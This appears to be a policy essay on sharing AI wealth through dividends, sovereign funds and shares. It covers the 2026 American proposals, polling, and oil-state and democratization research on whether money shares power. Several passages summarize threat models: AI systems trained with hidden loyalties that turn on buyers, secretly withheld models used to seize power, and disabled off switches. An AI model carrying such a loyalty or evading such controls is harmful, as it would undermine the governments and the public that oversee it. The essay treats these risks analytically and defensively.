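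Sharing health gains could have the opposite effect from sharing money. Jones finds that society should accept much more risk if AI also makes people live longer, because the lives AI saves help offset the lives it endangers. A public that expects AI to cure cancer might be less patient with a delay than one that expects only cheaper goods.

Both models treat society as a single far-sighted person. Data on real people support the idea that people will pay more for safety as their incomes rise, though estimates of the size of the effect vary. Workers usually want higher pay for more dangerous jobs, so economists can use wages to estimate what they would pay for safety. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017) estimated that a 10% rise in income raises that amount by 5 to 7% in the United States and by about 10% elsewhere. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn followed American wages from 1940 to 1980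 and found a rise of 15% or more for the same increase in income.

Even the larger estimate implies that a modest dividend would have little effect. A payment of $1,000 a year, about what the largest American proposal would provide at first, would add less than 2% to the average American's consumption and raise the amount they would pay for safety by perhaps 1 to 3%. The income effect becomes important only if AI makes most people several times richer, and by then much of the danger may have passed or already caused harm.

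### The American proposals of 2026

The largest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would transfer 50% of their shares to a public fund as a one-time tax. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in cash to citizens and partly for services such as health care. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's starting value at $7 trillion, enough to pay each American just over $1,000 a year if the entire payout were in cash.

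Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes in the companies. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplies, and one of them would have to be an expert in AI safety. Their legal goals would include public safety, but also workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress when its text appeared. The bill still had not passed in early November, when *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) listed it among the plans for sharing AI wealth. If it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

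OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. In July the Financial Times reported that the company was discussing giving 5% of its shares to the US government. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion and says that other leading AI companies would also contribute 5%. The plan would probably need an act of Congress. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and no agreement seems to have followed.

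Altman proposed a version of the idea in 2021, before the talks. He suggested requiring large companies to contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, and paying every adult in cash and stock (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). These contributions would add up to far more than a single gift of 5%.

In the economic framework that accompanied Amodei's policy essay, Anthropic recommends government policies for different levels of unemployment. At 5%, more people could hold government-backed investment accounts, and those accounts could hold stakes in AI companies, which they cannot do now. At 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, Anthropic suggests new taxes and possibly a basic income, a public wealth fund or shared equity, though it says it is least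 sure about this last group of policies.

In October Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, with up to 2% more each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations and direct payments to particular groups as possible uses. The announcement made the gift subject to shareholders' approval. Eight days later, the company's filing for a stock market listing described the shares as already contributed, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Until the company settles how to govern the fund, Anthropic's board decides where the money goes, so the public has no enforceable claim.

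The sums differ enormously. The last column below assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year, split equally among about 340 million Americans, although only Sanders's bill sets that rate.

| Proposal | Stake | Estimated value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | About $6 |
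| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic | $75–100 billion | About $11–15 |

If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of half, the payment would be about $100 a year. A payment of $6 or even $100 seems unlikely to change many votes on AI, in either direction. A 5% stake could still influence the government that holds it.

### When the regulator owns shares

Critics of public ownership fear that a government with AI shares will regulate AI less. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that officials would remove rules and suppress competition to increase the companies' value. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build their own AI models. Senator Sanders replies that votes and equal representation on the companies' boards would let the public block harmful decisions.

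A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, calls the conflict of interest a weak objection because the economy already depends on AI companies doing well. Taxes support this reply, since the 21% federal tax on company profits already gives the government something like a 21% non-voting stake in any profits AI companies make. Owning 5% of the shares would raise its total claim to only about 25%, but owning half would raise it to about 60%. Shares also make losses more visible. A strict safety rule would reduce tax receipts gradually, but it could cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by hundreds of billions of dollars in an afternoon.

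The best statistical evidence supports the critics. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared thousands of publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. But governments owned and ran the public facilities outright, and most of these had no shareholders. A small passive stake in a company should create a weaker conflict of interest.

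Tobacco shows how a government can come to protect a company that pays it. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with the amounts depending on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its payments to the states, and more than thirty state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond. States have nevertheless raised cigarette taxes many times since, and smoking has fallen sharply. (Those taxes bring in revenue, so raising them was no great financial sacrifice.)

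Owning a tobacco company doesn't by itself determine how strictly a government regulates tobacco. Japan's finance ministry holds more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and Japan was slow to restrict smoking. Thailand's government owns its national cigarette maker outright, yet in 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. Thailand also has a public health agency funded directly by a surcharge on alcohol and tobacco taxes. An AI regulator with secure funding and no responsibility for the shares would have a similar advantage.

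Both sides cite Norway, partly because they confuse two kinds of ownership. Norway's wealth fund invests oil money abroad and usually holds only a small percentage of each company. Separately, the state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and taxes oil profits at 78%, and this dependence on oil revenue is what Nathan Sanders and Schneier should worry about. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil fields since 1991, and most new cars sold there are electric, but it also keeps looking for more oil. A state with a large stake in an industry seems willing to make it cleaner but much less willing to shrink it. By analogy, a government that owned shares in AI companies might readily require testing but resist a pause in development.

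Norway's wealth fund illustrates a risk of holding technology shares. Its ethical rules bar it from investing in some companies, including tobacco producers. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies.

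Alaska has put part of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid citizens a yearly dividend directly since 1982. Alaskans strongly defend these payments. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. After Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, his successor won office promising larger ones.

There is less reason to think that the dividend makes Alaskans protect oil companies. The fund holds shares, bonds and property around the world, so a new rule on drilling would hardly affect next year's payment. Alaskans did reject higher taxes on the biggest oil fields in 2020, but oil also provides jobs and much of the state's revenue. No study seems to have separated the dividend's effect on such votes from these other interests. OpenAI's proposal takes Alaska as a model, but a fund that held mainly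 AI shares would lack the diversified investments that protect Alaska from this conflict.

The federal government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is too recent and too unusual to show much. The government bought 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Intel also faces few safety rules that would hurt its profits, so the government has had little to relax.

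A deal over chip exports is more worrying, because the US government took a share of sales in return for lifting a restriction it had imposed for national security. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China certain AI chips that it had blocked that April, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip for 25%. The money may not have been decisive, since Nvidia had lobbied hard and officials also argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

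### How the form of payment changes the incentive

Suppose each citizen receives $1,000 a year, and a new safety rule cuts AI companies' profits and value by a fifth. Each citizen's loss depends on where the money comes from.

| Source of the $1,000 | Yearly loss from the rule | Influence over the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | Nothing, while the payer can afford it | None |
| Non-voting AI shares | $200 | None |
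| Voting AI shares | $200 | Votes, and perhaps board seats |
| Broad tax, with 5% of its base in AI | $10 | Only through ordinary law |

A loss of $200 need not turn a well-informed person against the rule. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, $200 is worth paying for any rule that lowers a person's yearly chance of dying by more than 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should readily accept the loss. The danger is that people will notice a smaller payment but not the catastrophe that the rule prevented. The government would also have to explain a $70 billion drop in payments nationwide.

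Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends holding non-voting shares in a separate fund, so that politicians cannot use ownership to control what AI models say or to shield a favoured company. The separation is sensible because it keeps the regulator from managing the investment. But non-voting shares give the public a financial reason to oppose limits on AI without giving it any extra power to impose them.

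Voting shares are better for safety only if someone uses the votes to promote it. A commission could replace directors who rushed out a dangerous model, and board members might learn of a problem before any regulator did. But a president who wanted to beat China could choose nominees who would push the companies to go faster. The public's voting power might also shrink. AI companies that reinvest their profits pay few dividends, so the fund in Sanders's bill might have to sell shares to make its 5% payout. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade.

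A broad tax on income, consumption or profits creates the smallest conflict of interest for the government. Nathan Sanders and Schneier instead mention taxes on data centres' energy use and on the text AI models produce. These taxes would give the government a reason to want more AI use, much as payments tied to cigarette sales gave states a reason to keep tobacco companies in business. But the revenue would at least depend on how much people use AI rather than on how fast it advances, so a pause in training new models would cost the Treasury less.

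A fee on dangerous development, with the proceeds paid to citizens, could reverse the incentive. It would work like Canada's carbon dividend, with higher charges bringing larger payments. But if the fee stopped the dangerous work, the payments would stop too.

### What voters want

Americans like the idea of a public stake in AI companies, at least when a pollster describes it briefly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half were told that Senator Sanders had proposed it, and the rest were told only that a senator had.

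Without the name, 69% of the 849 people asked supported the proposal, including 21% who supported it strongly. With the name, 64% of 841 people supported it, including 24% who did so strongly. Chance alone could produce a difference close to five points in samples this small. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger difference among Republicans, whose support was 59% without the name and 48% with it.

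The question probably overstates firm support because people could choose only between degrees of support and opposition, with no option to say they were unsure. When Verasight offered that option in a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it. The support question also left out any drawbacks, such as a fall in the value of pensions that hold AI shares.

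Safety rules were even more popular than the share transfer. In the same survey, 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results, 89% wanted independent review before release, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block risky systems. These questions had no "unsure" option either. Even so, a dividend has little room to increase support for rules that eight or nine people in ten already favour. It might matter more for rules with obvious costs, such as a long pause, which Verasight didn't ask about.

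Voters have been stricter with data centres. On November 3, 2026, they sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

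These votes slow AI somewhat, but they are a poor substitute for safety rules. A company turned away by one town can build in another town or country, and the vote doesn't lead anyone to test its AI models more carefully. If the votes slowed American companies while a rival abroad kept going, they could also narrow the capability gap, which raises the risk in models of an AI race.

Sharing could weaken this opposition. Diamandis reports that in October President Trump called for companies to pay a "dividend" to communities that host data centres, but did not name an amount. Money does not always win people over, however. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the researchers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year per person. Many people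 seem to have been willing to accept the site as a civic duty but not in exchange for money.

### Is unfairness behind the demand for limits?

If people want to limit AI mainly because they resent who profits from it, sharing the profits could reduce support for safety rules. Some observers suspect that AI companies are counting on this. Kalash writes that giving up a little equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation or a public backlash. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation.

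Many people are suspicious of AI. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Nearly three-quarters expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

But personal financial loss cannot explain most of the support for limits. Only 25% said that AI companies had made their finances worse, while 81% wanted the government to be able to block risky systems. Even if all of that 25% wanted the government to have this power, at least 56% of respondents supported it without reporting such a loss. Concern about catastrophe was also about as common as concern about jobs. Of those surveyed, 46% were very concerned about AI that humans could no longer control, 48% about biological or chemical weapons and 47% about job losses.

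The differences by age suggest the same conclusion. Among adults who heard the version without Sanders's name, 81% of those under 30 supported the share transfer, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 52% of the older group strongly supported government power to block risky AI, compared with 41% of the younger group. If resentment over money were the main reason for wanting limits, we would expect stronger support for them among the younger group. Age affects political views in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

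The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that sharing could even help, because people who worried less about corporate domination might give more attention to extinction and other harder problems. The post offers no evidence for this, and people who feel financially secure might just as easily stop thinking about AI altogether.

An experiment could settle much of this, but none on AI seems to have done so. Verasight varied only the sponsor's name. In experiments published in 2019, Baobao Zhang persuaded American workers that automation threatened jobs, but this did not change their views on welfare, trade or immigration. Zhang did not offer them a share of the gains or ask about AI safety. In a direct test, researchers would promise some people a payment that depended on AI profits and others the same sum from ordinary taxes. They would then ask both groups whether they supported a safety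 rule that was certain to reduce those profits.

Experiments with real shares suggest that ownership can change political views. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, apparently because they had learned more about the economic cost of conflict. Yotam Margalit and Shayo later gave people in England money to invest in the stock market. The participants moved to the right on economic questions, partly because they came to distrust markets less. New owners of AI shares might worry more about a disaster that would wipe out their investment, or they might come to trust the companies more.

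## Does sharing income also share power?

A dividend may change how people vote on AI, but that matters only while their votes count. Citizens of Qatar get free schooling and health care, pay no tax on their wages and mostly work in well-paid government jobs. They can't vote out the emir, and in 2024 Qatar abolished elections to its advisory council after holding them once. A government can therefore share income generously without sharing power. AI could let many more governments do the same, and they might stop paying once citizens had no way to make them continue.

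### Replacing the people who can refuse

Most tyrannies eventually end. The ruler dies without a capable heir, loses a war, or gives an order that the army ignores. A regime with advanced AI might survive all of these, and a tyranny that never ended could do as much harm as a disaster that killed millions.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how few people a coup might need with the help of AI. A coup today usually needs many people, because soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out the new government's orders. Any of them may refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many of them hung back,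 and the lawmakers inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

Protest movements depend on such refusals too. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied major campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, partly because peaceful protesters were better at winning over soldiers and officials.

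Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make these people unnecessary. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into the systems they sell, so that an army's robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people inside an AI project could keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

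A dividend of any size would do little against these plots. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and letting more than one institution use the most capable models. The last is a form of sharing, but the recipients that matter most are those that can check a leader, such as a legislature or a court.

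Rich, established democracies have hardly ever suffered a successful coup. This may be partly because too many people would refuse to take part. If so, the record is weak evidence that a country would be safe from coups once its army and civil service are mostly machines.

### The intelligence curse

Power could also drain away from citizens without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make an argument that comes down to four steps:

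1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they gain from it. Educated workers bring in more tax and profit, and people whom a government neglects may vote it out or revolt.
2. AI that does nearly all work better and more cheaply will bring in the money without them.
3. The same AI will make a revolt easier to detect and put down.
4. Governments and companies will then have much less reason to spend money on people, and those that keep spending may fall behind their rivals.

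Much depends on how much self-interest matters in the first step. Retired people do little paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mostly serve them, take up about a third of American federal spending. Older Americans vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cross them. This is good evidence that people can keep an income without being economically useful, but weaker evidence about a world in which nobody is useful. Retired people have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials and soldiers uphold election results.

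The third step has some support from ancient history. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more equal. Drones could reverse the change if a small group controlled them and needed no one else to fight.

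One objection to the fourth step is that generosity would become very cheap. If AI made the economy twenty times larger, a government could give everyone today's average income for 5% of output. A rival that spent nothing on its people would gain only a slight advantage. Drago and Laine answer that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that geopolitical tensions have risen lately despite record wealth. In some countries that already live on income their citizens don't produce, governments have not been generous even when they could easily afford it.

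A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* finds its scenario implausible because AI would have to stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous. That is a fair point about priorities, since loss of control might come first. But if people kept control of such AI, they would still have to decide whom it should serve.

### What oil money does to governments

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer the nearest test, because a government that sells oil can do without much of its citizens' work and taxes. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy called such countries "rentier states" and noticed that their governments could ignore or bribe their critics. Later scholars made the point with "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American revolutionary slogan. Large statistical studies followed, notably Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*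 in 2001.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil helps autocracies last. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Results for existing democracies are mixed. Oil may stabilise rich democracies with strong institutions and undermine poorer ones.

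In an experiment in Indonesia described by Ross, Laura Paler divided 1,863 villagers into groups and had some think of public money as tax and others as a windfall. The tax group did more to monitor officials than the windfall group. People who live on AI dividends and pay no tax might likewise pay less attention to what their government does.

Sceptics point out that when a country's oil income rises, its government doesn't usually become less democratic in the following years. Ross replies that short booms matter less than decades of high income, and that the effect began only around 1980. Until 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. Afterwards, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. In between, many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, which gave rulers far more of the money. (Ross is a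 party to this dispute, having written one of the main replies to the sceptics.)

Companies prefer to invest in stable democracies, so bad government tends to reduce oil production. The link between oil and dictatorship therefore seems unlikely to exist because dictators pump more oil, and the true effect of oil may be larger than the measured effect.

Smith and Waldner make a more damaging criticism in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil and foreign protection helped some tiny sheikhdoms there survive as independent states, while similar places without oil were mostly absorbed into larger countries and so are missing from the data. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and oil may even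 have helped some new democracies survive.

According to Ross's review, Thad Dunning argues that oil revenue makes the rich less afraid that voters will tax away their property, so in very unequal countries they resist democracy less. AI revenue could plausibly have the same effect, at least on rich people who don't own AI companies.

The dispute is mostly about the average oil producer, but the intelligence curse is about extreme cases. In most oil countries, the government still needs citizens to work, fight and pay some tax. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where oil and gas income per citizen is very high and foreigners do most of the work, citizens have comfortable lives and little political power. Smith and Waldner's criticism makes it doubtful that oil caused this, but the Gulf states show that such a system can last for decades.

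Rulers with similar resource income can share very different amounts of it. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, although better clinics would have cost a small part of the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler spent money on his people to remove a credible threat of revolt. If so, AI might weaken a ruler's reason to share by removing that threat.

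Norway is the standard exception, with a national fund of over $300,000 per citizen and one of the world's healthiest democracies. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a critical press, before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. The LessWrong commenter objects that Norway and a country like Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions were the reason.

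Norway is also only a partial test of the curse. Oil brings in about 30% of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from Norwegians' work and spending. Its experience suggests that a strong democracy can handle a huge windfall, but no country has yet shown that a democracy can survive when its citizens' work is worth almost nothing.

### Why elites gave votes as well as money

In the nineteenth century, many Western elites who feared revolution extended the vote to the poor instead of buying them off with money, even though voters could then demand both money and power. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a commitment problem. A payment made under threat of revolution did not guarantee that payments would continue after the threat had passed.

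Suppose a revolution would be worth 4 units a year to the poor, after subtracting the damage it causes. The elite can afford to pay them 10 units, but will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible one year in five, the payments average 2 units a year, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. If the poor have the vote and use it to set taxes that bring them 6 units every year, they no longer want a revolution, and the elite would rather pay 6 than lose everything.

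The vote works as a commitment because it changes who makes next year's decision. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) extends the theory to countries where elites later take the vote back in a coup, so the commitment is not absolute.

If the poor in this example could threaten revolt every other year, the payments would average 5 units and nobody would need to give them the vote. The theory therefore implies, oddly, that people who are always ready to rebel get less representation. Some evidence supports this. Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel and colleagues (2018) found that in the local assemblies Russia created in the 1860s, peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often.

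Scholars disagree about whether the threat of rebellion led Britain to extend the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 enlarged the electorate from about 500,000 to 800,000, still fewer than one man in five. Acemoglu and Robinson cited statements by the prime minister, Earl Grey, to show that he was responding to the threat of rebellion. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread those statements. In support of Acemoglu and Robinson's view, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the rural riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

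It is also doubtful that elites could choose between giving people votes and giving them money. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that governments lacked the means to redistribute income through taxes before they extended the vote. Elites may have chosen not to develop those means so that nobody could use them to take the elites' money. Today's governments can tax and pay people, but they would similarly be unable to redistribute an AI company's profits if the company moved them out of reach.

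Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, lists other explanations for why rulers share power. One is that rulers give citizens the vote to make them fight harder against foreign enemies. That reason would disappear if human soldiers were no longer needed. Treisman himself argues that in about two-thirds of the cases since 1800, democracy came because rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes, such as calling an election they expected to win. Good AI advisers might prevent many of those mistakes.

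Oil monarchies still make the kind of payment that Acemoglu and Robinson distrust. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced roughly $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay. In 2020, when oil prices were low, the government tripled its sales tax and ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, and Saudis had no elected parliament that could object.

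Under this theory, citizens who expect AI to weaken them have reason to use their current bargaining power to get lasting rights as well as money. But the people giving up power also face a commitment problem. Rulers might step aside in return for compensation, but afterward they can't make anyone pay it. Harmful institutions often persist for this reason, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains. The owners of a dominant AI company might likewise keep control, even if the public offered to leave them very rich.

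### What a dividend changes

As long as it was paid, a dividend would prevent the poverty that Drago and Laine fear, but it wouldn't give a government any new reason to keep paying it. Alaska's voters were able to punish a governor who halved their dividend because they already had the vote.

Iranians had less protection. In December 2010 their government raised fuel prices and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. It left the amount unchanged for years while prices soared, so within a decade the payment lost more than three-quarters of its buying power without the government having to announce a cut.

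Money gives people some independence. Someone with a year's income in the bank can join a strike, work for an opposition party or turn down a job with the secret police. But people who depend on the state for their income may be less willing to oppose it. In *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), Bryn Rosenfeld found that middle-class people in former communist countries were less supportive of democracy if they worked for the state. Payments can also win gratitude. In Uruguay, Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared poor households just above and just below the cut-off for a cash benefit, and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government that paid it.

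The design of a dividend can reduce this dependence. If everyone gets the same amount under a fixed formula, officials can't easily reward supporters or punish critics. Todd Moss, then at the Center for Global Development, proposed that poor countries with oil give the revenue to citizens and tax part of it back, so that people would care how the government spent it. The idea fits Paler's results from Indonesia, but taxing a gift from the state may not make people as watchful as taxing their wages.

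*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to doubt that income would last without influence. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without human work. As AI takes over jobs in business and government and much of the writing and entertainment, that reason weakens in all three at once. Companies that earn most of the money can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws can further reduce people's income and influence, even if nobody plans this and no AI rebels.

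A slow decline of this kind could be hard to notice. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, while lobbying reduces the public's share of income by 2% of its previous level each year. After 35 years, the public's income would be about 14 times higher, but its share would have halved. People might see little to complain about because their incomes were rising. But political influence depends on how much people can spend compared with everyone else, so they would be losing the ability to defend their income even as it grew.

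The argument is theoretical, since no past economy has run without human workers. People might also use AI to protect themselves. If everyone had an AI system that followed its owner's wishes, it could read every bill before parliament and warn of a cut long before it happened. But the warning would help only if people could still act on it.

### What can a ruler take away?

Two questions test whether an offer shares power: can the giver take it back, and can the recipient use it against the giver? The answers differ for each form of sharing.

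| What people hold | How they could lose it | How far it helps them resist |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | The payer stops, or inflation erodes it | Slightly, through savings, unless people come to depend on it |
| Individual capital account | The state seizes it, or the owner sells | More, because savings outlast a missed payment |
| Voting shares | The state seizes them, or the company dilutes them | Against managers, while courts work |
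| Guaranteed access to AI | The supplier cuts off a rented model | Potentially a great deal, if the ruler's AI isn't much better |
| Legal limits on rulers | The ruler repeals or ignores them | A great deal, if those with weapons obey the law |

Even a democracy can cut people off from their money. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesters who had blocked central Ottawa. Two years later, a federal court ruled that the government's use of these powers was unreasonable. Having money didn't protect the protesters, but the ruling may restrain future governments.

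Individual capital accounts, like the investment accounts in Anthropic's economic framework, give each person investments instead of a yearly payment. It is harder for a government to quietly seize an account in someone's own name than to cancel a payment, but these accounts are still not safe. In 2008, Argentina's government, with the approval of Congress, took over the country's private pension accounts, worth more than $20 billion, and moved the savers into the state system.

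Voting shares can help against some of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. Shareholders could demand an independent audit for hidden loyalties or remove a chief executive who kept the best model for private use. But they would have little power over a president who already had a loyal robot army.

Access to AI might help people more directly, for instance by letting them find evidence of a plot in public records. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in the case. That would make court cases fairer, but it wouldn't cover a secret surveillance programme. Drago and Laine would go much further and give everyone AI controlled by its user, so that people could also earn a living with it.

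A rented model is a weak safeguard against tyranny because the supplier can switch it off when people need it most, whether by choice or under government pressure. A downloaded model stays with its owner, but running a strong one takes more chips and electricity than most people have. Broad access to strong models would also include people who want to cause mass harm, and that danger has to be weighed against the protection.

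Legal limits address seizures of power most directly. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from use inside the United States, stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance, and give a court or legal panel an off switch for the military's autonomous systems. He also suggests training those systems to respond to legitimate oversight instead of blindly following orders, which would partly restore the check that human soldiers provide by being able to refuse.

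All of these limits depend on someone enforcing them. A court's off switch won't work if the army's engineers have secretly disconnected it, nor will training an AI to refuse unlawful orders if someone has also trained it to obey one person. Outside inspectors would have to check both. But a limit built into the weapons before a crisis is much more likely to restrain a ruler than a payment the ruler can stop afterwards. Cash does worst on both tests, although people need it for other reasons and may find it easier to defend their rights if they aren't hungry.

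### Who should hold the shares?

Putting shares in AI companies into a state fund could concentrate the power that sharing is meant to spread. A government with half the votes in every large AI company would have strong influence over the makers of the most capable AI, on top of its control of the army and the regulators. An elected government might use that influence well, but a president who wanted to stay in power illegally would face fewer independent people who could refuse to help, and could press the companies for the kind of loyal AI systems that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

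Research on oil gives some reason to take this seriously. Ross argues that oil began to protect autocracies only after governments took control of the industry. He also cites Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who studied five oil-rich former Soviet states and concluded that oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry. But five countries are too few to settle the matter, and Norway has not become less democratic even though its government has long owned most of the country's main oil company.

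Sanders and Schneier worry more about the opposite, companies gaining influence over the government that owns them. They propose instead a publicly run AI model that competes with private ones. Swiss public institutions have built a modest version called Apertus, which is much more open than leading commercial models but doesn't seriously compete with them in ability. A public model would give people another supplier if a company cut them off, but it wouldn't help if the government wanted to cut them off.

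Supporters of public ownership can reply that citizens, rather than the government, could own the shares directly. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers for very little, and managers and wealthy investors ended up with much of the economy.

A ban on selling shares can keep ownership from becoming concentrated. In 1971 the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by creating corporations and giving about 80,000 people 100 shares each. Shareholders receive dividends and elect the directors, but they can't sell their shares unless their corporation's shareholders vote to allow it. This arrangement has kept ownership widely spread for more than fifty years. It also left out children born after the law passed, unless their corporation later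 voted to include them, so a similar plan for sharing AI gains would need a rule for newcomers.

Hundreds of millions of small owners would still struggle to act together. Individual American investors vote only about 30% of their shares, and someone who owns a tiny part of an AI company has little reason to study its safety tests. Independent trustees could vote on everyone's behalf, with a legal duty to stop the company from helping anyone seize power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of this general kind, and Amodei cites it as an example of the extra checks that AI companies need.

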